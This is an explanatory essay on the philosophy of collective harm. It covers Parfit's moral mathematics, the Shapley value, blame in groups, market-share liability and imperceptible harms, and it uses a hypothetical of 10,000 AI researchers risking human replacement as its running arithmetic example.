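# Individual responsibility for tiny or unneeded contributions to a civilization-scale catastrophe

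## The question and the case used throughout

In moral philosophy, the problem of collective harm is how to decide what each person is responsible for when many people's acts add up to a serious harm but no single act seems to matter. Each contributor can say, often truthfully, that the same harm would have happened without her, even though it would not have happened if nobody had contributed.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), mentions two ordinary activities that raise the problem, buying mass-produced T-shirts and driving to work. One purchase more or less will probably change nothing for any worker at the factory, and it is hard to believe that one person's drive today will make climate change any worse. But enough purchases and enough car trips do a great deal of damage. The same puzzle arises when the damage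 is as large as possible. Suppose that thousands of researchers develop artificial intelligence, and that AI replaces humanity as a result of their joint work. Would each researcher be responsible for a fraction of that catastrophe, all of it, or none?

### Where the debate comes from

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover published "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which started the modern debate. It opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover observes that if this excuse is good, it is equally good for a hired killer or a gas chamber overseer, since someone can always be found for those jobs too. Most people will not take the excuse seriously in such cases, but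 it is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He thought the usual responses, which assign all responsibility to the person at the top or to the organisation as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility, and he wanted to restore a place for the individual.

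The most influential treatment is a chapter in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". The mistakes are:

1. Crediting each contributor with the joint outcome divided by the number of contributors (Parfit's name for this is the share-of-the-total view).
2. Assuming that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count, and never those of a set of acts to which it belongs.
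3. Ignoring very small chances, even when they concern very many people or when people run them very many times.
4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. Ignoring effects on very large numbers of people because they are imperceptible, that is, too small for anyone affected to notice.

Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit took back the list's claim about sets of acts and wrote that "the mistake was mine".

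### A fraction, all, or none

The share-of-the-total view is attractive because the shares add up to exactly the harm done. It also fits the feeling that a minor participant in a vast enterprise is less guilty than someone who did it all alone.

The answer "all of it" sounds less extravagant when the harm needed every contributor, since any one of them could have prevented the whole harm by staying away. Dividing responsibility can seem wrong even when the harm did not need everyone. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, few people would hold each shooter responsible for only half of the death.

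The argument for "none" is that, as Nefsky explains, if the outcome will be the same whether or not a person contributes, her holding back seems superfluous to that outcome, and it is unclear what point it has. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the ideas behind today's AI tools, voiced regret about his life's work, he called "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" the "normal excuse" (Fortune, 2023).

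The excuse is sometimes reasonable. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), a short essay on consequentialism, describes a case in which everyone else is determined to cause the harm and certain to succeed. It argues that a lone attempt to "cooperate" would then achieve nothing, and that the fault lies with the others rather than with a moral theory that excuses the one conscientious person. That seems right in that case, but the excuse becomes a problem when all the contributors are conscientious, each reasons correctly from the same theory, and the disaster happens anyway.

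Thompson argued this point in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Someone who says that another person would have done it shifts responsibility to that person. But that person can say the same, and so can the next, until everyone is excused. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which a group has caused a harm but no member counts as responsible for it. Anyone who answers "none" has to accept such gaps or explain why the excuse works for some people and not for others.

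### Three structures

Whether "it would have happened anyway" is true depends on how the individual acts combine. There are three structures to distinguish, and real disasters can mix them.

In some cases many small effects add up. Parfit imagines a suburb where most people drive to work on crowded roads. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves himself some time and delays, say, a thousand others by two seconds each. Nobody minds a two-second delay, but together the delays come to 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour, and when most people drive, everyone loses a good deal of time every day. Such effects can also be too small to detect, as with Parfit's "harmless torturers", each of whom adds slightly to the pain of a thousand people without any of them noticing.

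Elections work differently because they have a threshold, a number of contributions at which the outcome occurs. Glover notes that if one candidate has 1,000 votes, her rival loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and that a victory by one vote is a complete victory. If the rival gets 1,500, none of his votes is pivotal, meaning that he would still have won if any single one had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. His victory is an overdetermined outcome, one with more contributing causes than it needed.

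A contribution can also be unneeded because a back-up cause would have produced the same result. Glover's weapons scientist has no surplus of colleagues doing the same job, but if he had not done the work, the next candidate would have. Philosophers call such a back-up a pre-empted alternative. A person's replaceability is the extent to which others would do her work if she did not, and it ranges from none to complete.

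An excuse that works in one of these structures may fail in another. The commuter makes a thousand people arrive later, so even if nobody would notice if he stopped, it does not follow that he does no harm. Glover takes a similar view of someone who keeps an electric heater on during a power shortage and so leaves the whole community without current for an extra hundredth of a second. He argues that this tiny harm to each person should not count as zero when many such acts add up to a noticeable loss. The voter, by contrast, can truthfully say that her vote did not change the result, because her candidate would win with 1,499 votes as well as with 1,500. But before the count, she usually does not know that the margin will be so wide.

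The excuse "someone else would have done it" doesn't help the commuter unless another driver takes to the road whenever he stays off it. It applies to the weapons scientist, though Glover finds it incomplete even there. The scientist might have done more useful research instead, and refusing on principle might have influenced his colleagues. So the total consequences of accepting and refusing may differ even if the weapons get made either way.

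### Cause, wrongness and blame

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "responsible", which covers at least three questions.

One question is whether a person caused the outcome. On the usual test, she did if it would not have happened without her act. Thompson loosens this test for overdetermined outcomes, so that an act can count as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. He also warns that a cause is one factor among many, and that being one does not make someone the main cause, still less morally responsible for the entire outcome.

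Another question is whether it was wrong to contribute. Wrongness concerns whether an act should be done, so a person can ask about it before she acts. *The future of AI in our hands* (Persson and Hedlund, 2021) uses the term "forward-looking responsibility" for what individuals ought to do to steer the development of AI, and distinguishes it from "backward-looking" responsibility, which concerns praise and blame for things already done. Whether an act was wrong is also a separate question from whether it caused the harm. A nurse who gives a patient the contents of a mislabelled bottle may cause a death without having done anything wrong, and the two gunmen both act wrongly although neither shot made the difference between life and death.

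Finally, blame concerns how much the agent deserves criticism for what she did, and here her knowledge and freedom matter. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), Thompson defends holding people responsible for outcomes insofar as they cause them and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse them if it was deliberate or negligent. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means only that he did not choose which options he had, which does not automatically excuse him. Unlike the causal test, knowledge and freedom come in degrees. Thompson holds that one official can be more responsible than another even though responsibility does not come in proportionate shares, as compensation does when a court divides it.

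Glover adds that judging an act is different from judging a person. He discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives and learns that the rest will go free if he shoots one of them. Glover thinks he should shoot. If the traveller refuses because he cannot bring himself to do it, Glover thinks a fine character trait has too strong a hold on him. In Glover's view, the decision would be wrong, but the traveller may still deserve admiration.

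The question "a fraction, all, or none?" therefore need not have a single answer. A researcher might be one cause among ten thousand, act wholly wrongly by joining the work, and deserve little blame because she had good reason to think it was safe.

### Expected harm and the running case

AI has not replaced humanity, so anyone deciding whether to contribute has to consider risks. The standard tool is expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by the probability that the act brings it about. Parfit defines expected benefit in the same way. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, gives an example about saving lives. A 0.002% chance of saving a million people is worth 0.00002 × 1,000,000 = 20 lives in expectation, because repeating the gamble many times would save an average of twenty people per attempt. The arithmetic is the same for deaths, and Chappell concludes that an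 option not worth twenty certain deaths is not worth a 0.002% chance of a million deaths either. Parfit gives the example of a nuclear engineer who can perhaps reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk that her work will kill one person, but not the same risk that it will kill a million.

The running case applies this to AI. There are 10,000 researchers, all equally placed: no one of them has more influence than the others, knows more about the danger, or does a larger part of the work. There is a 10% chance that their joint work kills or permanently displaces all 8 billion people alive. These figures are inventions, chosen to make the sums easy, and are not estimates of how many people work on AI or of how dangerous the work is. For simplicity a person who is permanently displaced counts as a victim just as a person who is killed does. The expected number of victims is then

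0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000.

The figure of 800 million is a probability-weighted average, used in decisions to compare a 10% chance of losing everyone with smaller, more certain harms. It is not a forecast, because the gamble has a 90% chance of no victims and a 10% chance of 8 billion. Humanity also cannot repeat the gamble until the results average out to 800 million.

The case counts only people now alive. Including the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent makes the stakes far larger. If there were ninety-nine future people for every person alive today, the expected loss would be 80 billion people instead of 800 million, a hundred times as great. That could matter a good deal when a researcher weighs the risk against the benefits of the work. It would not change how the loss is apportioned, whether the researcher's share is one ten-thousandth of the total, all of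 it or none of it.

The 800 million is the expected harm of the joint work, not of any one researcher's part in it, and the case leaves open how the individual contributions combine. Perhaps each researcher adds a tiny amount of risk. Perhaps the danger appears once 9,000 people have joined, and the other thousand aren't needed. Or perhaps equally able applicants are waiting to fill every post. Each possibility gives the researchers a different excuse, even though the 10,000 people, the 10% and the 8 billion stay the same.

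## Dividing the total among the contributors

The share-of-the-total view gives every researcher in the running case the same answer, however their contributions combine. It divides the 800 million expected victims by the number of contributors, so each researcher's share is

800,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 80,000 expected victims.

If the catastrophe actually happens, the total is 8 billion and each share comes to 800,000.

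A ten-thousandth of 800 million expected victims is 80,000 people. If shares are proportional to work, someone who did a hundredth as much as the average researcher would still be responsible for 800 expected victims. An equal share drops below one expected victim only if more than 800 million people contribute. Dividing the total therefore doesn't show that a small part in this catastrophe is a small matter. However, this way of assigning responsibility is a bad guide for people deciding what to do.

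### Parfit's rescue missions

Parfit uses two stories about saving lives to argue against dividing the total among the contributors. In the First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with floodwater rising. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will be just enough to raise a lift and save all the miners. One man could either join the platform or go elsewhere and save ten other people on his own. If he goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take his place on the platform.

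Suppose all five go to the platform. On the share view, each saves 100 ÷ 5 = 20 lives, and the man was right to go because he could have saved only ten people elsewhere. But the other four would have saved the miners without him, so his joining them saves no extra lives, and those ten people die.

Parfit considers repairing the view by subtracting from a person's share whatever their joining takes away from the shares of the others. When the man joins as the fifth, the share of each of the other four falls from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 4 × 5 = 20. His own 20 minus their 20 is zero, so the repaired view correctly implies that he should go and save the ten.

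The repair fails in the Second Rescue Mission. A hundred lives are again at stake, but only four people can take part, and all hundred will die if any of them stays away. One of the four could instead save fifty other people on his own. His share of the joint rescue is 100 ÷ 4 = 25 lives, with nothing to subtract, because his joining doesn't reduce anyone else's share. The repaired view therefore implies that he should save the fifty, so fifty people are saved when a hundred could have been.

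To get this case right, the man must also count what his joining adds to the others' shares. The other three would save nobody without him and 25 each with him, so he adds their 75 to his own 25 and gets 100. But the same calculation gives each of the other three 100 as well. Parfit points out that a view on which every contributor produces the whole benefit is no longer a share view.

Both errors reappear when the contributors do harm. Suppose the risk in the running case would be the same with 9,999 researchers as with 10,000, and the last researcher must either take her post or do something else that is certain to kill 50,000 people. On the share view she should kill the 50,000, because that is fewer than her share of 80,000 expected deaths, even though staying out of the field protects nobody. Now suppose the danger arises only if all 10,000 take part, and her salary would let her save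 100,000 lives through charity. On the share view she should join, because 100,000 is more than 80,000, even though joining creates the entire risk of 800 million expected deaths.

### The difference an act makes

Parfit instead compares all the consequences of doing an act with all the consequences of not doing it. An act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, however many others also helped to cause the harm. In the First Rescue Mission the comparison is between 100 survivors and 110, and in the Second it is between 100 and 50. Chappell agrees that these are the numbers that matter, and that dividing them by the size of the group adds no moral insight.

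The rule departs from ordinary speech, as Parfit admits. He imagines a case in which he can save either J's life or K's arm, and knows that someone else will save J if he doesn't. Most people would say that saving J gives J an enormous benefit. On Parfit's rule it gives J no benefit, because J would have lived anyway, so Parfit ought to save K's arm.

Counterfactual impact also takes some care to calculate. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against assuming that everyone else would have behaved the same way regardless. In its example, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, but a government department would have spent $500,000 on nets if the charity had spent nothing. The charity should therefore subtract that $500,000 from its impact and add back whatever good the department did with the money elsewhere. Asking whether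 a contribution was pivotal is a different test, because it assumes that everyone else would have acted as they did.

The drawback of not dividing the total among the contributors is that the results of these comparisons no longer add up to it. In the running example, the gap can be enormous.

| How the contributions combine | Difference one researcher makes | Sum over all 10,000 | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
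| Each adds the same amount of risk | 80,000 | 800 million | 80,000 |
| The danger needs all 10,000 | 800 million | 8 trillion | 80,000 |
| The danger needs only 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |

(All figures are expected victims, and the table assumes that nobody replaces a researcher who stays away.) Eight trillion is a thousand times the number of people alive. The zero is also a problem. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. Neither made any difference to whether the world got calculus, so between them they seem to have contributed nothing. For a harmful case, Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early language model, and release it to the public. If the first release does all the damage, each of the ten can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway.

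Whether such sums reveal an error is disputed. The forum essay holds that the mistake lies in adding the individual effects together. It measures one person's effect by comparing the actual world with one that lacks that person's act, and the group's effect by comparing the actual world with one in which none of them acts. These are separate comparisons, so the individual effects need not add up to the group's effect.

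A post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), defends the same position more combatively. It responds to the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had criticised the effective altruist William MacAskill for telling donors that they save lives. Wenar asked whether a donor who pays for a bed net deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy, when the people who developed the nets and the boy's mother, who chose to trust the aid workers, also helped. The post treats this as the share-of-the-total view and replies that the contributors' credit can add up to more than the benefit without contradiction. In its example, two of three judges vote for a speaker in a debate, and the speaker and those two judges are each responsible for the whole victory.

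One reader objected that Wenar was asking how to divide a fixed amount of credit, while Parfit's rule is about what to do. The blogger answered that the post was responding to MacAskill's claim that a donor's action saves a life, not discussing how to give people social credit. The blogger told another commenter that "credit" meant only the strength of a person's reasons to act. If so, much of the disagreement is about what "credit" means. The Rescue Missions show that nobody should choose between acts by comparing shares, but they don't show that the donor deserves as much praise as she would for saving the boy alone. A person can deny that she does without making an arithmetical mistake.

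A more serious worry is that people who each consider only the difference they make may do badly as a group. Suppose that all four rescuers in the Second Rescue Mission, not just one, could each save fifty people elsewhere. They would save 100 people together but 200 separately. The post's reply is that each rescuer has to consider what the others would really do. If they would also go elsewhere when he does, he should go, since saving 200 people is better than saving 100. If they will insist on the joint mission whatever he does, he should join it, since that saves 100 people instead of 50.

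This advice is correct for each man. But if all four rightly expect the other three to be stubborn, they will all turn up at the platform, and a hundred people they could have saved will die. Parfit therefore adds a requirement for consequentialists. Someone who has done the best he could, given what the others did, should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better together, and whether he could have persuaded it to.

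### The Shapley value

Sempere thinks there is a better way to divide, which gets around both the double counting and the zeros. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out the gains when people cooperate. The method has four steps:

1. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time.
2. Record how much each person adds to the result at the moment of joining.
3. Do this for every possible order of joining.
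4. Average each person's additions over all the orders.

Sempere applies it to hiring. Suppose an employer has one post to fill and two qualified applicants, Ada and Ben, who have nothing else to do. The work has an effect of 100 units once the employer and at least one applicant have joined. The three of them can join in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Employer adds | Ada adds | Ben adds |
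|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, Ada, Ben | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Employer, Ben, Ada | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Ada, employer, Ben | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada, Ben, employer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, employer, Ada | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Ada, employer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |

The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding. Counting only the difference each person makes would give the employer 100 and the applicants nothing, because either applicant could replace the other. With seven applicants instead of two, the employer's average would be 87.5 and each applicant's about 1.8.

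When all the contributors are alike, the Shapley value gives each an equal share. Suppose the danger in the running case appears when the 9,000th researcher joins. In any given order, the person in 9,000th place adds 800 million expected victims and everyone else adds none. Each researcher is in that place in one of every 10,000 orders, so each one's average is 800,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 80,000 expected victims. The result is the same for any threshold from 1 to 10,000, because exactly one person in each order crosses it. By the same reasoning, Newton and Leibniz each get half of calculus, and each of the ten people who release GPT-2 gets a tenth of the damage.

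So for equally placed researchers, this more sophisticated method gives the same figures as the last column of the earlier table, and it has the same problem with the Rescue Missions. Someone who applies it only to the people on the platform still gets 20 lives in the First and 25 in the Second. The method gives a better answer if he also counts what each person could do elsewhere. In the Second Rescue Mission, the man who could save 50 people alone then adds 50 if he joins first, second or third, and 100 if he joins last, for an average of 62.5. That is more than 50, so he should stay. But to calculate this average, he must already know that the group would save the most people with him on the platform, and he can conclude from that alone that he should stay.

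More oddly, Ada and Ben each get 16.7 in the hiring example even though only one of them gets the job. If the work is harmful, the rejected applicant, who did none of it, has the same share of the harm as the one who did it. The method measures what a person could have added to various groups. That is reasonable for people bargaining over how to split a profit, but much harder to accept as a measure of guilt. Sempere's follow-up, *Shapley values II* (2020), collects other puzzles in which the Shapley value of an action is ambiguous or unintuitive.

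People can also go wrong by combining the two approaches. The forum essay on acting in concert describes an election worth $10 billion in social benefit, with 10 million voters on the winning side and a one-in-a-million chance that any one vote decides it. A vote is then worth $10,000 in expectation. A voter who takes her equal share of the benefit, $1,000, and multiplies it by the one-in-a-million chance gets a tenth of a cent, because she has discounted twice for the other voters. A researcher who multiplied her 80,000 by the chance that her own work decides the outcome would make the same mistake.

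### Dividing the blame of a group

The computer scientists Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide blame, without starting from the size of the harm. In their main example, the fish in a lake will die out if ten or more of its 100 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. Individually, the fishermen have almost no blame, since each correctly believed that his own restraint would change nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern find this unacceptable when the group is clearly at fault.

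They therefore begin with the group. Its degree of blame depends on how far its members could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and on what the coordination would have cost them:

group blame = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The number N sets how heavily cost counts. The group has little blame to divide if the fishermen share no common language and could not have organised at any bearable cost, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

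The next step is to divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, which is calculated from the blame each person adds to each possible subgroup. Friedenberg and Halpern justify this with three conditions: the individual amounts must add up to the group's blame, renaming people must not change anyone's amount, and a person who adds at least as much blame to every subgroup in one situation as in another must get at least as much blame in the first situation. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

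Suppose that in the running case the researchers could have cut the risk from 10% to 2% by coordinating, at a cost equal to a quarter of N. The group's blame is then 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06, and each researcher's share is 0.000006. The formula doesn't account for how bad the outcome is, so even this small degree of blame isn't necessarily negligible. Multiplied by 8 billion people, it corresponds to 48,000 victims.

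The method can also assign different amounts of blame to people who did the same thing. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, and five members vote no. One of the five, for whom changing her vote had a cost of 2,000, has a blame of about 0.073. Another, with the same beliefs but a cost of 500, has about 0.120. A member who voted yes still has about 0.022, because she could have pressured her colleagues.

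All this assumes that a group's blame can be divided among its members without remainder. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a 1968 argument by Cooper that it sometimes can't. The flavour of a good stew comes from the way its ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of it is due to any one ingredient. If group blame is like that, the individual amounts need not add up to the group's total, and the first of the three conditions fails.

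### Where division still works

Dividing responsibility for a harm is clearly useful when someone has to pay for it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a claim by Judith Sindell, who attributed her cancer to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Many companies had sold DES made from the same formula, and after so many years Sindell could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. Under ordinary rules she would have lost, because she could not show that any particular company had caused her illness.

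The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. If she won, each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. Lawyers call this market-share liability.

The rule suits that problem. Each injured daughter had been exposed to some company's pills, even if nobody could say which company's. Over many lawsuits, a company that sold a fifth of the pills would pay for about a fifth of the injuries, which is roughly what its pills had caused. This corresponds to the version of the running case where each researcher adds the same amount of risk. But when the danger arises only if all 10,000 researchers contribute, or only if at least 9,000 do, no researcher causes a separate portion of the harm the way each company caused some of the injuries.

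Even for DES, dividing the bill by market share could not have settled whether a company should sell the drug. An executive might know the danger and also know that rivals would fill any order she turned down. Her firm's share of a future bill might then be 20%, while withdrawing the drug might prevent almost no injuries. If instead doctors prescribed DES only because of her firm's advertising, withdrawing it might prevent far more than 20% of the injuries, even though the firm's market share was the same.

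A bill also has a fixed total, since the victim should collect her damages only once, but reasons to avoid doing harm have no such limit. Even the law doesn't always divide the bill at the outset. Under joint and several liability, as Friedenberg and Halpern note, the victim can recover the full amount from any one defendant, who must then try to get contributions from the rest. Rewards raise the same issue. One commenter on the 2026 post imagined a funder who pays $1 million for each life saved. If 100 doctors each perform one indispensable step of an operation, paying each the full rate would cost $100 million for a single life.

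### Who belongs in the denominator

Equal division is easy in the running case because all the researchers are equally placed. Real contributors usually aren't, so a fair division would have to weight them. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 researchers direct the work and that their part counts for half. Each director then has a share of 4 million expected victims, and each of the other 9,900 researchers has about 40,000. But this calculation assumes that half is the right proportion. To justify that figure, someone would first have to establish how much the directors contributed, which is a large part of what the division was supposed to settle.

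The Shapley value offers a principled way to find the weights, but it requires an estimate of what every possible subgroup would have achieved, and 10,000 people form 2^10,000 subgroups. Even if a computer only samples the orders in which people could join, it still requires an estimate for each sampled group. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that the Shapley value could in principle handle foreign aid projects whose benefits come in jumps, but argue that it takes far more information than aid workers ever have.

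The answer also depends on how one groups the contributors. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations, using clinics that a government has built. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, even though it sent the same reminders. AI researchers could likewise be grouped by laboratory. Dividing the 800 million expected victims equally among ten laboratories, and then equally among each laboratory's staff, would assign 400,000 to a researcher in a laboratory of 200 and 20,000 to one in a laboratory of 4,000.

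*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* raises another problem for the share view, which gives shares to people but not to machines. If someone pays a person $100 to deliver a life-saving medicine, the two of them split the credit. If she pays the same amount for a robot to deliver it, she keeps all the credit, so on the share view her act is twice as good. The post describes this as absurd, and the same absurdity arises with harm. If software took over half of the 10,000 research jobs and the risk stayed the same, each remaining researcher's share would double to 160,000, even though what they did had not changed.

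Outside the laboratories, investors paid for the work, engineers built the chips, teachers trained the researchers, and customers bought the products. If a million people count as contributors, each has an equal share of 800 expected victims. If everyone alive counts, including the future victims, each share is a tenth of a person. A researcher could even reduce her own share by recruiting. Provided the risk didn't grow, doubling the field to 20,000 people would halve her share to 40,000 expected victims without making anyone safer.

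Some of these counts are more sensible than others, and a court or a funder can choose one that suits its purpose. A researcher deciding whether to take a job doesn't need a count. She has to compare the likely results of taking the job with those of declining it, which doesn't require deciding whether the teachers and the chip engineers were contributors too.

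## Harms too small for anyone to notice

We can compare what happens if a person acts with what happens if she doesn't, but this is only useful when the outcomes differ. When she affects a great many people very slightly, the outcomes may seem the same. Nobody could tell whether she had acted, so it is natural to conclude that she made nobody worse off.

### The harmless torturers

Parfit tests this conclusion with a story about a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer has one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain.

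Then the torturers change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. Every switch still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer just as much as before, and each torturer still causes a thousand turns. But his turns are spread over a thousand people, none of whom would notice if he stayed at home. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers. In the Bad Old Days, a torturer could hardly deny that he had put someone in severe pain, but now it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because of him.

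The same thing can happen with benefits. In Drops of Water, which Parfit adapted from Glover, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart to be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit assumes that once the men have a tenth of a pint each, they couldn't feel the effect of another thousandth. So after a hundred people have contributed, any one of the other nine hundred could keep his pint and no wounded man would notice. If all nine hundred keep their pints, the men get a tenth of the water they could have had.

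Parfit points out that no contributor's pint is one man's ration. The water in the cart is divided equally among the men, so no single contribution gives any man a full pint instead of nothing.

Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone's effects fall on one person or are spread over a thousand, provided the total is the same. In his 1988 draft, he suggests that people who find it hard to care about scattered effects imagine the whole effect falling on a single person. He allows that a torturer may deserve less blame under the new system, because tormenting one man takes more brutality and some of the new recruits might have refused to do it.

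### The case for harmlessness

A torturer could defend himself like this:

1. However high the machines are already set, one more turn makes no difference that a victim can notice.
2. A person's pain can't get worse if he could not possibly notice any difference.
3. So one torturer's press makes nobody's pain worse.
4. Pain is the only harm that the machines do.
5. So one torturer's press harms nobody.

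Parfit stipulates that a single turn is unnoticeable and that pain is the only harm, so most of the dispute is about whether an unnoticeable change can make a pain worse.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky distinguishes two ways to resist such arguments. One can argue that the individual act does make a difference, or accept that it doesn't and argue that there can still be a reason not to do it. Parfit tried both. In 1984 he held that even if no torturer harms anyone, each acts wrongly because together they inflict great suffering. He also rejected the claim about unnoticeable changes, using the example of the wounded men to show what it implies.

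Suppose that a hundred people have poured in their pints and another person adds his. The men can't notice the difference, so if the claim is true, their thirst is at least as bad as it was before. The same holds for every later pint, up to the thousandth. If each pain in a series is at least as bad as the one before it, the last should be at least as bad as the first. So a man who drinks a whole pint would be no less thirsty than one who drinks a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

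To avoid this result, one must give up either the claim about unnoticeable changes or the assumption that "at least as bad as" is transitive (if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C). Parfit gives up the first. He holds that one pain is worse than another, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or wants it more strongly to stop. People make very small mistakes in reporting many of their experiences, so he sees no reason why they couldn't be slightly wrong about how much they mind a pain.

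### Whether the steps can all feel alike

Many philosophers find it hard to accept that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, calls an imperceptible increase in pain an oxymoron. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also finds the idea difficult to take seriously, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. One more turn of the switch increases the current and may make the victim's neurons fire faster, but neither matters unless he feels a difference.

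Kagan instead rejects the description of the case, arguing that at least one setting must feel different from the one before it. Suppose someone asks the victim at each setting, from 0 to 1,000, whether he is in pain. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, he would have to give the same answer every time. But in Kagan's version he is in no pain at 0 and in agony at 1,000, so his answer must change from "no" to "yes".

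Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, had already examined this kind of series in a case about one person. Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 (White 2017 describes the case in detail). Once a week, the man may move up one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never move down. He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each step seems worth taking. By the end he has $10 million and is in a great deal of pain. Quinn thought the case showed that standard theories of rationality need revising, but Arntzenius and McCarthy reply that his argument is mistaken. Chappell notes that they observed, as Kagan later did, that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same.

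A natural objection to Kagan is that the victim still can't tell any two neighbouring settings apart. Kagan answers that a difference too slight to notice in a direct comparison may still show up in other ways. Perhaps setting 66 feels the same as setting 0 and setting 67 doesn't. Or perhaps the victim reports mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr doubts that a comparison with some third setting will always be available. He also objects that the points where the pain changes may be imperceptible. If so, someone who thinks only perceptible differences matter can still deny that passing such a point does any morally relevant harm.

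Chappell's own account explains why both sides can seem right. "It seems the same to him" can mean that the victim's experience is the same, or only that he judges it to be the same. His experience can't stay the same at every step, because the first and last experiences differ. He may judge it to be the same at every step, but he could be mistaken, because comparing two pains usually involves remembering one of them, and memory doesn't preserve every detail. The torturer's defence works only if people who can't detect a change haven't undergone one, and there is little reason to believe that.

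This leaves open how much harm a given press does. Chappell calculates the average harm. If a thousand turns take a victim from mild to severe pain, the average turn adds a thousandth of the increase. One press gives one turn to each of a thousand victims, so the average press adds as much pain in total as fully torturing one person, which is what each torturer did in the Bad Old Days.

The turns don't all need to have the same effect. Suppose only 20 of the thousand change how a victim feels, each adding a twentieth of the pain, and the victims are all alike. A torturer who doesn't know which turns these are has a 1 in 50 chance of making one of them, and if he does, it affects a thousand people. The expected total is again 1/50 × 1,000 × 1/20 = 1 full torture.

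But a particular act's effect can differ from the average. If all the torturers press, each one makes the difference between 999 turns and 1,000, and that step may be one of the 980 that change nothing. A torturer who knew it changed nothing could truthfully say that his victims would have suffered just as much without him. In 1988 Parfit avoided the problem by stipulating that every press adds the same amount. He also said that when the effect of one more act differs from the average effect, the former is what counts.

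### Vague boundaries

Nefsky has a deeper objection to the idea that some press must make the difference. In a 2011 passage that Vance quotes, she describes cases in which the boundaries between better and worse outcomes are vague. Plucking one hair never turns a man with a full head of hair into a bald man, although plucking enough of them does. If the boundary between mild and severe pain is like that, it is a mistake to look for the press that crosses it. Vance accepts the consequence that no single torturer causes any harm. He grants that this is odd, since it seems to mean that a thousand zeros add up to agony, but thinks that the case as Parfit describes it allows no other answer. (He still thinks it is wrong to join in.)

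In a 2013 blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, Chappell argues that Nefsky has mistaken a matter of degree for a vague one. It may be vague when a fish population stops counting as "healthy", but the number of offspring it will produce is not, and overfishing gradually reduces that number. Likewise, "severe pain" has no sharp boundary, but pain comes in degrees, so a victim can be slightly worse off even when the same label still applies.

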